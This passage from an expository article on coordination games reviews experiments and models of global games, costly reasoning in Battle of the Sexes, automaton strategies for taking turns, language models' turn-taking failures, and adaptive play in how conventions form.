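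In one version, the safe payment was 20, and at a Y of 44 the risky option paid only if at least nine students chose it. If private errors are tiny, a student at the cutoff should consider every number of other risk-takers from 0 to 14 equally likely. At 44, the chance that at least eight others take the risk is 7/15, so the risky option is worth 20.5 on average. Just below 44, one more risk-taker is needed, and the option is worth less than 18. The predicted cutoff is therefore 44, although the group would do best if everyone took the risk whenever Y was above 20.

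In *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, Heinemann reports that more than 90 percent of students used a cutoff whether Y was public or private. In this version, the average cutoff was about 42 with private hints, as predicted for hints of that size, and 38 when everyone saw Y. Across all versions, private hints raised the cutoff by an average of 3.6 points. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), an earlier paper on the experiment, adds that students with public information settled on a cutoff quickly and earned more.

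Frydman and Nunnari point out that cognitive noise could explain why the two conditions were so similar, since each student would perceive even a public number slightly differently. But when Y was public, the average cutoffs in the four versions were 6 to 11 points below the predictions for tiny private errors, which put them closer to the efficient outcome. Cognitive noise might explain why people use cutoffs, but not why they set them so low. Strategic uncertainty could also explain why people use cutoffs because, as Heinemann notes, other strategies do poorly when players are unsure about one another.

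*An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Ioannou and Makris, 2019) reports a single-round experiment in which private hints made even less difference. Students could pay £9 or £10 for a chance to receive £12.50, which required nearly everyone in their group of 17 to pay. Half paid when they knew the exact prize, and 46 percent paid when they had only a private hint, although the theory predicted that nobody with a hint would pay.

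When the number of participants was uncertain, only 5 percent paid. The uncertainty also made the gamble worse, so doubt about others may not fully explain this shift. In the £9 version, even a student who was certain that everyone else would pay would win only about £8.99 on average.

### More precise information makes people bolder

In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino varied the size of the private errors. Their subjects played in pairs, and each could pay 18 to take a risky action. When the number was between 0 and 100, the action paid off only if both players took it, and each then received that number. The efficient cutoff is therefore 18, and the risk-dominant cutoff is 36.

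The numbers averaged 50. The poorer the hints, the more weight players should give to this average, which makes the risk look more attractive and lowers the cutoff. As hints become more precise, players near the cutoff become less sure which side of it the other player is on, so the cutoff should rise towards 36. The results went the other way:

| Standard deviation of error | Predicted cutoff | Average cutoff | Average cutoff when subjects also stated beliefs |
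|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |

When the hints had no error, more than three-quarters of the subjects used the efficient cutoff. Pairs stayed together for all 50 rounds, which may have helped them, but subjects with precise hints used similarly efficient cutoffs in a separate test with changing partners.

Subjects with precise hints estimated the number accurately, so their low cutoffs didn't come from misjudging it. They were more optimistic than the theory predicts about their partners taking the risk, while subjects with poor hints were more pessimistic. Szkup and Trevino call these departures from the theory "sentiments". Subjects' beliefs were still close to what others actually did. Those with precise hints earned an average of 34.5 per round, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned if everyone had followed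 the predicted cutoff.

These results suggest that cognitive noise doesn't necessarily lead people to the risk-dominant outcome, if it works like a small private error. The high rate of investment in Frydman and Nunnari's experiment also suggests this. Szkup and Trevino also found that quantal response equilibrium couldn't reproduce the cutoffs for the two larger errors, no matter how often they assumed players made mistakes.

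### Global games with limited reasoning

Level-k reasoning might explain why people become more cautious when their information is worse. In 2016 the economist Terri Kneeland applied it to the speculative attack experiment and found that it fitted the data better than full equilibrium reasoning. Helland, Iachan and colleagues tested the idea in *Information quality and regime change*, with 160 students playing a similar game in groups of ten. Equilibrium theory predicted that the cutoff would fall from 41.4 to 37.8 when the largest possible error in the hints rose from 10 to 20. In the first round, the cutoff instead rose from 37.1 to 42.8. This is weak evidence on its own because there were only 16 groups, but it agrees with Szkup and Trevino's results.

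Helland and colleagues assume that level-0 players always take the risk, so level-1 players expect plenty of support and use a low cutoff of about 21 or 22. Level-2 players rely on level-1 players to take the risk, but poor hints make it harder to predict whether enough of them will. In the fitted model, the larger error raises the level-2 cutoff from 34 to 43. The model classifies 22 percent of students as level 1, 56 percent as level 2 and the rest as equilibrium players.

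These results depend on several assumptions. If level-0 players' choices make every level of participation equally likely, the model predicts the same cutoff as equilibrium theory. Helland and colleagues also assume that players dislike risk, and without this assumption the share of equilibrium players rises to 71 percent. Finally, in 94 percent of decisions, the fitted model replaces the player's level-k choice with a random one, weighted towards the option that the player expects to pay more. Errors in choosing, like those in quantal response equilibrium, may therefore explain the model's success as much as limited steps of reasoning do.

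## Battle of the Sexes when thinking is costly

Suppose Ann and Bob are playing Battle of the Sexes, where Ann prefers the concert and Bob prefers the film. If they played every week, they could take turns. If one option stood out, they might both choose it, although even small conflicts of interest weaken such focal points. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022), in *Coordination and Sophistication*, studied the case where the two play once, cannot talk and have no focal point. They argue that Ann and Bob can still coordinate if both believe the same player thinks further ahead, and that they will then both choose the other player's favourite.

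### Thinking that never settles

Ann might reason that Bob will go to the film, so she should too. But Bob may expect her to insist on the concert and go there, in which case she should go to the concert after all. Alaoui and colleagues call this a responsive path of reasoning, because further thought could always change her mind again. An absorbing path settles on one choice. If an American driver and a British driver meet on a narrow road and neither knows where the other is from, each keeps to the usual side without thinking further. Both paths are absorbing, but the drivers still fail to coordinate.

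Kets and Sandroni (2020), in *A Theory of Strategic Uncertainty and Cultural Diversity*, study reasoning that does settle on a choice. In their model, everyone has an impulse to choose one option. People first consider following their impulse, then find the best reply to the impulses they expect others to have, then the best reply to that, and so on. If their choices eventually stop changing, the result is an introspective equilibrium. Kets and Sandroni allow unlimited steps to show that limited reasoning doesn't drive the results, and most of their results need only two steps.

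In this model, similarity helps people match, because people from the same culture tend to have the same impulses. But it can also keep them in an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose people should choose the better of two options if they expect at least 20 percent of others to choose it. In a society with a single culture, 90 percent of people share the common impulse, but nobody knows whether their impulse is the common one. Someone with an impulse towards the worse option expects 82 percent of the others to share it (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). That leaves 18 percent for the better option, so this person chooses the worse one.

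Suppose half of the population belongs to a second culture, and people expect only 66 percent of the other culture to share their impulse. The same person then expects 26 percent of people to have an impulse to choose the better option, and chooses it. Diversity makes people's own impulses a poorer guide to what others will do, so payoffs matter more.

*The Value of a Coordination Game* (Kets, Kager and Sandroni, 2022) uses introspective equilibrium to show how incentives can backfire. If nobody would otherwise invest, a subsidy may lead some people to invest but not others. When mismatches lower payoffs, everyone can end up worse off than if nobody had invested.

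Kets and colleagues add that introspection may not lead to consistent expectations in Battle of the Sexes. If Ann and Bob can learn nothing about each other from their own impulses, each further step of introspection makes both of them switch, as in level-k reasoning about similar games. They would never decide if they had unlimited time to think, so what they do depends on the step at which they stop.

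### What another step is worth

Alaoui and colleagues assume that people stop when the next step of thought costs more than it is worth. Not thinking costs nothing, each further step costs more than the last, and the cost eventually exceeds any fixed amount. They call a player more sophisticated if each step costs that player less.

The value of a step is the most that a player could gain by discovering that their current choice is wrong:

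value = the largest possible [payoff from the best reply − payoff from the current choice]

where "largest" means across everything the other player might do.

Suppose a match gives r to the player who prefers that outing and 1 to the other, with r greater than 1. If Ann is currently leaning towards the concert, the worst she could discover is that Bob is going to the film. Switching would then earn her 1 instead of 0, so the next step is worth 1. If she is leaning towards the film, she might discover that Bob is going to the concert. Switching would then earn her r instead of 0, so the next step is worth r.

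In the following example, r is 1.5. Each step costs Ann 0.4 more than the one before, and costs Bob 0.7 more. Both start by considering the film and change their minds at every step.

| Outing in mind | Next step | Cost to Ann | Value to Ann | Cost to Bob | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | First | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Concert | Second | 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Film | Third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
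| Concert | Fourth | 1.6 | 1 | – | – |

Bob stops thinking after two steps and Ann after three, each with their own favourite in mind, the film for Bob and the concert for Ann.

If r is high enough, the players always end up at their own favourites and fail to coordinate. Once a step of thinking costs more than 1, a player who has their own favourite in mind stops, however large r is. If r is large enough, a player who has the other's favourite in mind keeps going until they reach their own. If r were only 1.1, Ann would have stopped at the film instead of taking the third step.

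### Equals and unequals

Ann's choice also depends on how far she thinks Bob has reasoned. If she thinks he stopped earlier than she did, she chooses the best reply to the choice he stopped at. Otherwise she follows her own reasoning, because she can't follow his any further.

In the example, both know that thinking is easier for Ann. Bob goes to the film because his reasoning stopped there. Ann's reasoning stopped at the concert, but she can tell that Bob's stopped at the film, so she goes there too. They coordinate on Bob's favourite. They need to agree about who thinks more deeply, but they don't need to be right.

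If Ann and Bob consider each other equals, Alaoui and colleagues predict that both will follow their own reasoning, so when r is high, Ann goes to the concert and Bob to the film. But this doesn't quite follow from their formulas. If thinking cost Bob the same as Ann in the example, he would still stop reasoning after two steps and choose the film, and Ann, who takes three steps, could notice this and join him. The prediction needs the extra assumption that people who meet an equal don't look for such differences.

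With that assumption, lowering the cost of thinking for both players doesn't prevent the mismatch. If each step cost them both half of what it originally cost Ann, Ann would take five steps and Bob six, and each would still stop at their own favourite. A limit on reasoning lets the players reach a decision, but it helps them coordinate only if they think their limits differ.

The prediction for unequal players fails if r is very high and Ann is unsure what Bob will do. In the basic model, she is certain at each step about his choice. If she instead thinks there is some chance that he will go to the concert, she should go there whenever that chance is above 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 40 percent when r is 1.5 but less than 5 percent when r is 20, so a small doubt would then be enough to make her choose the concert, and the pair would mismatch again. Alaoui and colleagues acknowledge that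 with such doubts, their mechanism would work only for a middle range of stakes.

### Playing against a high or low scorer

In spring 2022, Alaoui and colleagues tested the model with 183 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. The students first took a reasoning test. The researchers told 106 that their score was very high and 43 that it was low. These students also saw their partner's label before each game. The other 34 had middling scores and played without labels.

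If both players chose the same option, one received 50 and the other received either 51 or 70, depending on the round. The options were labelled with arbitrary letters, and players did not learn the results between games. The table shows the percentage of players who chose the option that paid them more.

| Player and partner | Match pays 51 or 50 | Match pays 70 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| High, with high | 54.4 | 67.9 |
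| High, with low | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Low, with low | 53.5 | 60.5 |
| Low, with high | 62.8 | 60.5 |

As the model predicts, high players gave way much more often to low players than to each other. Low players' choices didn't depend reliably on their partner's label. This also fits the model, in which low players follow their own reasoning whichever label their partner has. But with only 43 low players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

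The evidence on stakes is weaker. High players insisted more often against each other when the stake was larger, as predicted, but everyone played the smaller stake first, so practice might explain the change. The model also implies that the partner's label should matter at least as much at the larger stake. The gap between the two kinds of partner widened from 19 to 31 points, but the change was not statistically significant.

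Alaoui and colleagues also checked whether each person's four choices were consistent with the model. Nearly 90 percent of high players and about two-thirds of low players broke its rules at most once. At least 75 percent of people who tossed a coin for every choice would do the same, so the low players' choices were no more consistent with the model than random ones.

### How much the labels helped

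At the larger stake, the choice rates imply that a randomly drawn pair of one high and one low player would match 53 percent of the time, with 38 percent at the low player's favourite (0.632 × 0.605) and 15 percent at the high player's favourite (0.368 × 0.395).

| Pair | Would match, smaller stake | Would match, larger stake |
|---|---|---|
| High and high | 50% | 44% |
| Low and low | 50% | 48% |
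| High and low | 54% | 53% |

Mixed pairs coordinated more often than pairs of equals, but only 3 or 4 percentage points more often than two people tossing coins would. The larger effect that Alaoui and colleagues emphasise is mostly a difference in which equilibrium the players reached. At the smaller stake, mixed pairs would reach the low player's favourite 41 percent of the time. High players paired with each other would reach one equilibrium 19 percent of the time and the other 32 percent, so they would still coordinate about half the time. About three-quarters of the matches in mixed pairs were at the low player's favourite.

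Being labelled a poor reasoner was therefore an advantage. At the larger stake, a low player in a mixed pair would earn 34 on average and the high player 29, still slightly more than the average of 26 in a pair of high players.

Low players could have gained much more. Since 63 percent of high players gave way to them at the larger stake, a low player would have earned 44 on average by insisting and 18 by giving way, but 40 percent of low players gave way. If all of them had insisted, mixed pairs would have matched 63 percent of the time instead of 53. As the model would predict, low players seem not to have foreseen how their partners would treat them. This limit on reasoning seems to have prevented some matches, although low players may also have had other reasons for giving way.

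High players made a similar mistake with each other. At the larger stake, 68 percent insisted, so giving way would have earned 34 on average, compared with 22 for insisting. However, they could not all correct this by giving way, because then they would all mismatch.

### Testing other explanations

The labels might have worked for simpler reasons, such as by acting as a focal point, with players following a rule like "the low scorer gets the favourite". If so, low players should have insisted more against high players than against each other, but they didn't do so reliably.

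Another possibility is that low players have something like a first-mover advantage. If Bob stops thinking early, it is as if he had announced that he was going to the film and then switched off his phone, so Ann can only join him.

Alaoui and colleagues propose a modified game to separate this idea from their own. A match still pays 70 to one player and 50 to the other, and the players still get nothing if each goes to the other's favourite. But if each goes to their own favourite, both lose r. A player who commits first should still choose their own favourite, because the other will then choose it too.

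The cost of thinking now works in the opposite direction. If Ann has the concert in mind, thinking one step further might show her that Bob is insisting on the film. Switching would then earn her 50 instead of losing her r, so that step is worth 50 + r. If she has the film in mind, the next step is worth only 70. When r is well above 20, players therefore tend to stop at the other person's favourite. A deeper thinker expects a shallower one to give way, and so insists on their own favourite.

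For the experiment, the researchers used a similar game without negative payoffs:

| | Other insists | Other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | 130 | 230 |
| Give way | 190 or 220 | 170 |

A player's own payoff for giving way to someone who insists depended on the round. When it was 220, the next step of thought was worth 90 to someone planning to insist and 60 to someone planning to give way. The model then predicts that high players should insist more against low players than against each other. In the experiment, they insisted 25 percent of the time against low players and 23 percent against each other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the payoff was 190, the next step was worth 60 in both cases, so the model makes no prediction. Yet high players clearly changed their behaviour in these rounds, insisting 35 percent of the time against low players and 19 percent against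 each other.

The results count against a first-mover advantage, which predicts that high players would give way to low players more often. But they offer little support for an explanation based on costly thinking, since the only clear change came where the model makes no prediction.

Under a simpler rule that fits just as well, people who face an equal or better reasoner choose the option that does best against an opponent who tosses a coin, and people who face a worse reasoner choose the best reply to that choice. This rule gives the same predictions about labels in both games. In two-option games like these, the option where the next step of thought is worth less is always the one that does better against a coin-tosser. The experiment therefore can't show that people stopped because further thought wasn't worth the effort.

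The students also played a stag hunt in which the safe choice paid 30 and a successful stag hunt paid either 50 or 70. Between 74 and 88 percent of labelled players hunted stag, depending on the labels and the payoff. Alaoui and colleagues say that this fits their model at both payoffs, but their own formula implies that players should lean towards the safe choice when stag pays 50, because the next step of reasoning is then worth 30 to someone planning to hunt stag and only 20 to someone planning to play safe. Most players hunted stag anyway, perhaps because they saw the better outcome as the obvious one. In that case their reasoning was absorbing, and the model predicts little about their choice.

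These figures come from the April 2022 working paper. Alaoui and colleagues made the same main claims in a version dated December 2022.

### Whether people have a fixed depth of reasoning

If some people consistently think further ahead than others, their partners might learn to recognise them. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested whether level-k reasoning is a stable trait by having 116 Ohio State University students play ten games from two families.

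In a typical undercutting game, players chose a number from 1 to 7. A player won $10 from the other by choosing exactly one less than the other's number, or by choosing 4 if the other chose a higher number. A level-1 player, who expects the other to choose at random, picks 4. A level-2 player picks 3 and a level-3 player picks 2, so each choice reveals a level. In the guessing games, each player tried to match a given multiple of the other's guess, such as 0.7 or 1.5.

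People's levels were moderately consistent across the undercutting games, but a person's level in one guessing game barely predicted their level in another. Even the ranking of players changed from one guessing game to the next. Scores on quizzes of intelligence, memory and related skills mostly did not predict levels in either family of games.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Georganas and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Stahl and Wilson in which 35 of 48 people counted as stable, but the standard required only a 15 percent probability that a person was the same type in a second set of games. In another experiment with 22 games, people's average level in the first half explained 37 percent of the variation in the second half.

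Georganas and colleagues suggest that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, and that only some games prompt people to use it. They changed one guessing game so that some choices were best whatever the other player did. Very few people switched to those choices, which suggests that many weren't working out best replies at all. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had found more support for level-k reasoning in the same family of games, after giving people longer instructions and testing whether they could calculate best replies.

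One reply to part of this criticism is that, in the cost-benefit model, a person's level depends on the stakes, the difficulty of the game and beliefs about the partner, so the same person can reason further in one game than in another. But Georganas and colleagues point out that if levels can change freely, knowing someone's level in one game doesn't help predict their level in the next. The model therefore needs independent evidence of how much effort thinking takes, or at least of how levels respond to stakes and partners. In the Ohio experiment, some people changed their choices when they faced the highest scorer on the quizzes, but neither their own scores nor their levels predicted who would.

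Players can coordinate in Battle of the Sexes without stable levels of reasoning, as long as they agree about who thinks further. In Barcelona, the researchers created that agreement by labelling the players, although the two reasoning tests they used had a correlation of only about 0.24. Without labels, people would have to judge each other from what they had seen before. If depth of reasoning varies as much as it did in the guessing games, two strangers may have little reason to reach the same judgement.

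## Taking turns in a repeated game with limited memory

Two people who play Battle of the Sexes every week can take turns giving way, so they don't have to choose one person to give way every time. They need to remember little more than whose turn it is.

Suppose Ann and Bob play the game repeatedly. Meeting at the concert gives Ann 10 and Bob 7, meeting at the film gives Ann 7 and Bob 10, and going to different places gives both nothing. If they always meet at the concert, Ann gets 10 a round and Bob gets 7. If they alternate between the concert and the film, each gets 8.5 on average. The total is 17 a round either way, so taking turns makes the split fairer without increasing the total.

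### Strategies as machines

The number of states in a finite automaton measures how much memory taking turns requires. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) describes how such an automaton works. It starts in one of its states, and each state produces a choice. A transition rule then determines the next state from only the current state and the other player's latest choice.

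A machine with one state makes the same choice in every round, so one state is enough for the strategy "always go to the concert". Alternating requires two states, one for each choice.

Two machines that simply switch every round will miss each other forever if they start out of step. The following machine avoids this problem, still with only two states:

| State | Choice | Next state if the other chose concert | Next state if the other chose film |
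|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concert | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Film | 1 | 1 |

If Ann and Bob both use this strategy, they alternate as long as they match, and after any mismatch they both go to the concert and start again. Recovering from a mistake requires no extra memory, but they must share the convention that the concert comes first.

### What the second state is worth

Now suppose each state costs its owner c points a round.

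| | Ann earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always concert | 10 − c | 7 − c |
| Alternating | 8.5 − 2c | 8.5 − 2c |

Bob prefers alternating if c is below 1.5, but he can't bring it about alone. If Ann's machine has one state and always chooses the concert, a second state earns Bob nothing extra, because his best reply is to go to the concert every time.

If Ann's machine alternates, the second state is worth much more to Bob. With only one state, his best option is to go to the film every round and meet Ann there every other round, which earns 5 − c. So he should keep the second state unless it costs more than 3.5.

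When c is between 1.5 and 3.5, the cost of memory makes alternating an inefficient equilibrium. If c is 2, for example, alternating leaves each player with 4.5, while always meeting at the concert would leave Ann with 8 and Bob with 5. Both would be better off if they both used simpler machines, but neither can gain by simplifying alone.

### Why turn-taking survives a taste for simplicity

The best-known result about such machines comes from Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, which studies infinitely repeated games in which players care about both their payoffs and the size of their machines. In the simplest version, a player always prefers a higher payoff and prefers a smaller machine only when payoffs are equal.

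Even this weak preference changes which outcomes are stable. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players follow "cooperate until the other betrays me, then betray forever". This strategy takes two states, but neither player uses the second while both cooperate. Either player could drop it and earn the same with a smaller machine. But the smaller machine can't punish, so the other player would gain by betraying. No pair of machines that cooperate in every round is an equilibrium under these preferences. The players can still cooperate in the long run, but they have to punish each other at the start so that the punishing states are used.

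Alternating in Battle of the Sexes has no such weakness. Each player uses both states, and dropping one would cut their average payoff from 8.5 to at most 5. The players also don't need a threat to keep them alternating, because anyone who goes to the wrong place gets nothing that round.

A preference for small machines rules out some wasteful equilibria. Suppose Ann and Bob alternate but deliberately miss each other every tenth round, so that each earns 7.65 on average. Without that preference, this can be an equilibrium if each threatens to insist on their own favourite forever once the other strays from the pattern, because the one who strayed could then earn at most 7 a round. The same kind of threat can sustain patterns in which the players mismatch up to almost 18 percent of the time.

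Abreu and Rubinstein showed that when players prefer smaller machines, their long-run choices must pair up one to one. If Ann and Bob sometimes both choose the concert, Ann can't at other times choose the concert while Bob chooses the film. In Battle of the Sexes, that leaves only equilibria in which the players always match in the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same small dislike of complexity delays cooperation.

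Chen doubts that players would simplify so carelessly. In his alternative, lean equilibrium, a player drops a state only if nobody would then gain by changing strategy. Players therefore keep the punishing state in the prisoner's dilemma, because without it the other player would gain by defecting. People who think one step ahead in this way could cooperate from the start.

### When memory has a price

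Players with Abreu and Rubinstein's preferences would build an enormous machine to gain a single cent. Hernández and Solan instead subtract a fixed amount from a player's payoff for every state in the machine, and let players choose at random among machines of the same size. As this amount becomes very small, almost all the equilibrium payoffs that the preference for small machines had ruled out become possible again, including payoffs from play that wastes rounds.

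Hernández and Solan's proof uses machines that go through three phases. The players first punish each other, to keep the punishing states in use. They then follow a long, fixed sequence of choices, and finally settle into a repeating cycle that produces the intended payoffs. The machines reuse states from the long sequence to run the cycle. Each player picks these states at random, so the other can't identify them and exploit the gaps. Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk at length and then get down to business.

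The result shows that whether players eliminate wasted rounds depends on details of the model. It doesn't suggest that real couples would waste time this way, since the machines must grow as the penalty for using memory shrinks. Abreu and Rubinstein also objected that randomising is complicated, so players who dislike complexity would avoid it. Hernández and Solan reply that a player may not know which of many possible partners they will meet, and that this has the same effect as meeting a partner who randomises.

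Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, give a more general model in which each player chooses a Turing machine, which is a mathematical description of a computer program. The player's payoff can depend on the machine's running time, its memory or anything else about how it works, not only on the number of states. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, describe the approach as a generalisation of Rubinstein's earlier work on automata.

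When the effort of computing a strategy reduces a player's payoff, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that choosing at random takes slightly more effort than always making the same choice. Against an opponent who chooses at random, any fixed choice wins just as often and takes less effort, so a player should switch to one. The opponent should then switch to whatever beats that choice, and the two would keep switching forever. Halpern and Pass give conditions that guarantee an equilibrium.

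Battle of the Sexes doesn't have this problem as long as fixed choices take the least computation, because when two players always meet at the same place, neither can do better by changing. Without a payoff penalty for randomising, the game also has a bad equilibrium in which each player goes to their own favourite with probability 10/17. They match only 48 percent of the time and earn about 4.1 each. In that equilibrium, a fixed choice earns a player just as much as a random one, so even a tiny penalty for randomising removes it.

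### Getting into step

Randomness is still useful at the start, when Ann and Bob have no convention about who goes first. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) studies how players can use the history of play to coordinate. The players follow the same rule and repeat the game until they match. Their options are identical, with no meaningful names or order, so they can tell them apart only by who chose what in earlier rounds.

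Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose the same one of three identical boxes. They choose at random in the first round and match a third of the time. If they miss, there is only one box that neither has chosen. This makes it a focal point, so both choose it in the second round and are certain to match.

With only two boxes, no such guarantee is possible. After a mismatch, each player can either stay or switch, and they miss again if both do the same thing. Because their positions are mirror images, no fixed rule can make one stay and the other switch. The best they can do is each toss a coin after every mismatch, which takes two rounds on average but has no upper limit.

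Tossing a coin also works with more options. After a mismatch, each player chooses at random between their own last choice and the other's, so they have an even chance of matching in every later round. With m options, the players fail to match in the first round with probability 1 − 1/m, and then need two more rounds on average, so the expected total is 1 + 2(1 − 1/m) = 3 − 2/m rounds. With three or five options, players can do better by creating a focal point.

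| Identical options | Best average number of rounds | Earliest round by which players can guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Never |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | Never |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | Never |
| 7 | 2.71 | 4 |

Kuusisto and Rönnholm let players remember everything that has happened, so limited memory doesn't explain the missing guarantees in the table. Greater computing power wouldn't help either, because the players lack a difference between them that both can use.

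The players must also agree on a rule. Kuusisto and Rönnholm proved that only one rule achieves the best average unless there are four options, and they argue that rational players should therefore follow that rule. With four options, infinitely many rules are equally good, so the players would first have to coordinate on one of them.

Ann and Bob's options have different payoffs, but their positions are symmetric because each has a favourite and a second choice. If they treat the two roles alike, they too have to randomise until they first match, and can then start alternating.

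### Intelligence and taking turns

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested whether mental ability affects this process among students at the University of Warwick. The students took a reasoning test and returned two days later to play in separate groups of high and low scorers. The researchers didn't tell them how the groups were formed, and of about 100 students asked afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence. Within each group, students played a series of repeated games, each with a new partner. Each game had a 75 percent chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted four rounds on average.

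In the prisoner's dilemma, both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. The rate then rose to between 80 and 90 percent among high scorers but stayed at about 40 percent among low scorers. In the stag hunt, both groups soon learned to hunt stag together and kept doing so. Hunting stag was not especially risky in this game, since it was the better choice for a player who was at least 52 percent confident that the other would do the same.

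In Battle of the Sexes, a match paid one player 48 and the other 25. High and low scorers matched about equally often and earned about the same. But high scorers took turns more often, by more than 10 percent even in the long run, while low scorers were more likely to repeat the previous round's outcome. Once a pair had started alternating, players in both groups rarely stopped.

Low scorers were therefore more likely to use the arrangement that needs only one state, as one would expect if they found it harder to use memory. But the experiment didn't measure memory, and Proto and colleagues point to other difficulties. A player has to think of alternating, convey the idea through choices alone and hope that the partner understands. With new partners and short games, the players also had less reason to alternate, because someone who got the worse outcome with one partner might get the better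 one with the next.

Proto and colleagues attribute the much larger gap in the prisoner's dilemma to temptation. Betraying a cooperative partner earned 50 instead of 48 in that round, and a player had to keep the later losses in mind to resist. In the stag hunt, or when taking turns, a player who leaves the pattern loses money immediately. To test this, they designed a version of Battle of the Sexes with a compromise that paid both players 48, but let either of them earn 52 by insisting while the other compromised. High scorers compromised more often and were less likely to break off a successful compromise, just as they were less likely to break off cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

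Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence disrupted coordination in a Battle of the Sexes with a small payoff difference, because more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. In the one-shot experiment by Alaoui and colleagues, high scorers instead gave way to low scorers more often than to each other. Repetition may explain the difference, since insisting now might teach the partner to give way later.

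Experiments that test memory more directly have studied cooperation. In 1998, Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some also took a turn at the card game Memory after each round. Those students were more likely to use a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and less likely to use "keep your choice if it paid well, otherwise switch". Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos also used the prisoner's dilemma in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022). Mixing high and low scorers on an intelligence test led to more cooperation overall than separating them, although the high scorers earned less than they did among themselves.

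These results may not carry over to taking turns. Basic tit-for-tat and the "keep or switch" rule each need two states, as does alternating, so the number of states can't explain why extra mental load favoured one rule over the other. Chen mentions Banks and Sundaram's measure of complexity, which accounts for how closely a strategy has to monitor the other player. By that measure, taking turns should be easy once under way, since players can follow the pattern without watching each other.

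### Language models that insisted on their favourite

Limited memory can't explain a failure to take turns if the player can see the full history. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B on ten-round games, including Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. Every prompt included the choices and scores from all earlier rounds.

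GPT-4 failed most clearly when it played against a simple program that alternated between the options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so it matched the program in only half of the rounds. It scored 50 points over ten rounds, whereas taking turns would have earned it 85. Changing the option labels, the story or the currency made no difference.

GPT-4 could detect the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted correctly from the fifth round onwards, or from the third if the prompt presented the game as one between two other players. When they then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before making its own choice, it began alternating in the fifth round.

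They also had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In Battle of the Sexes, people matched more often and earned more when GPT-4 made a prediction first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction step slightly increased mutual cooperation but didn't change people's scores.

The failure looks like the result of a computational limit, because an extra step of processing reduced it while the game and its history stayed the same. In the original tests, the models had to answer with a single token, roughly one word, so they couldn't work anything out in writing first. But the new prompt also directed GPT-4 towards the other player's behaviour, which may have helped more than the extra computation.

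The broader finding by Akata and colleagues, that language models are worse at coordination than at other games, is less secure. They scored each model against what it would earn if it got its highest payoff in every round. In a game that pays one player 10 and the other 7, a player who takes turns perfectly earns only 85 percent of that maximum, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse play.

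Later models have had mixed results. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the final rounds, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found coordination rates between 62 and 85 percent. Those rates cover six games, including matching pennies, in which one player tries not to match. Neither set of rates measures how often the models took turns, because two players can also match in every round by always choosing the same player's favourite.

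## How a population with short memories settles on a convention

Ann and Bob can take turns because they keep meeting each other. People also have to coordinate with strangers, for example when greeting, driving or choosing a word, and conventions help them do this. A convention is an equilibrium that a population keeps playing because its members expect each other to. Nobody has to propose it, and people can arrive at one even if each remembers only a few past encounters.

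Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how this can happen without common knowledge and with very little rationality. His model, adaptive play, works as follows:

1. A record holds what people did in recent encounters, say the last twenty. Each new encounter pushes out the oldest.
2. Two people meet to play the game. Each knows about a few of the encounters in the record, drawn at random.
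3. Each expects the other to act like the people in that sample, and chooses the best reply.
4. Occasionally someone makes a mistake and chooses something else.

Memory here means the number of past encounters a person draws on, not the number of internal states in a strategy. Players take only one step of reasoning, starting from experience rather than a guess about how unthinking people behave.

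### How partial information ends a mismatch

Suppose drivers on a narrow road know only about the latest encounter, in which the northbound driver kept left, the southbound driver kept right, and they blocked each other. The next northbound driver expects the southbound driver to keep right, so he keeps right too. The next southbound driver keeps left for the same reason, and they block each other again. Because both drivers always have the same information, each new pair switches sides together, and this continues forever.

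Now suppose the record holds the last two encounters, and each driver hears about only one of them. If both hear about the same encounter, they mismatch as before, but if they hear about different ones, they match. They therefore have an even chance of matching. Eventually everyone in the record has kept to the same side, and then only a mistake can disturb the convention.

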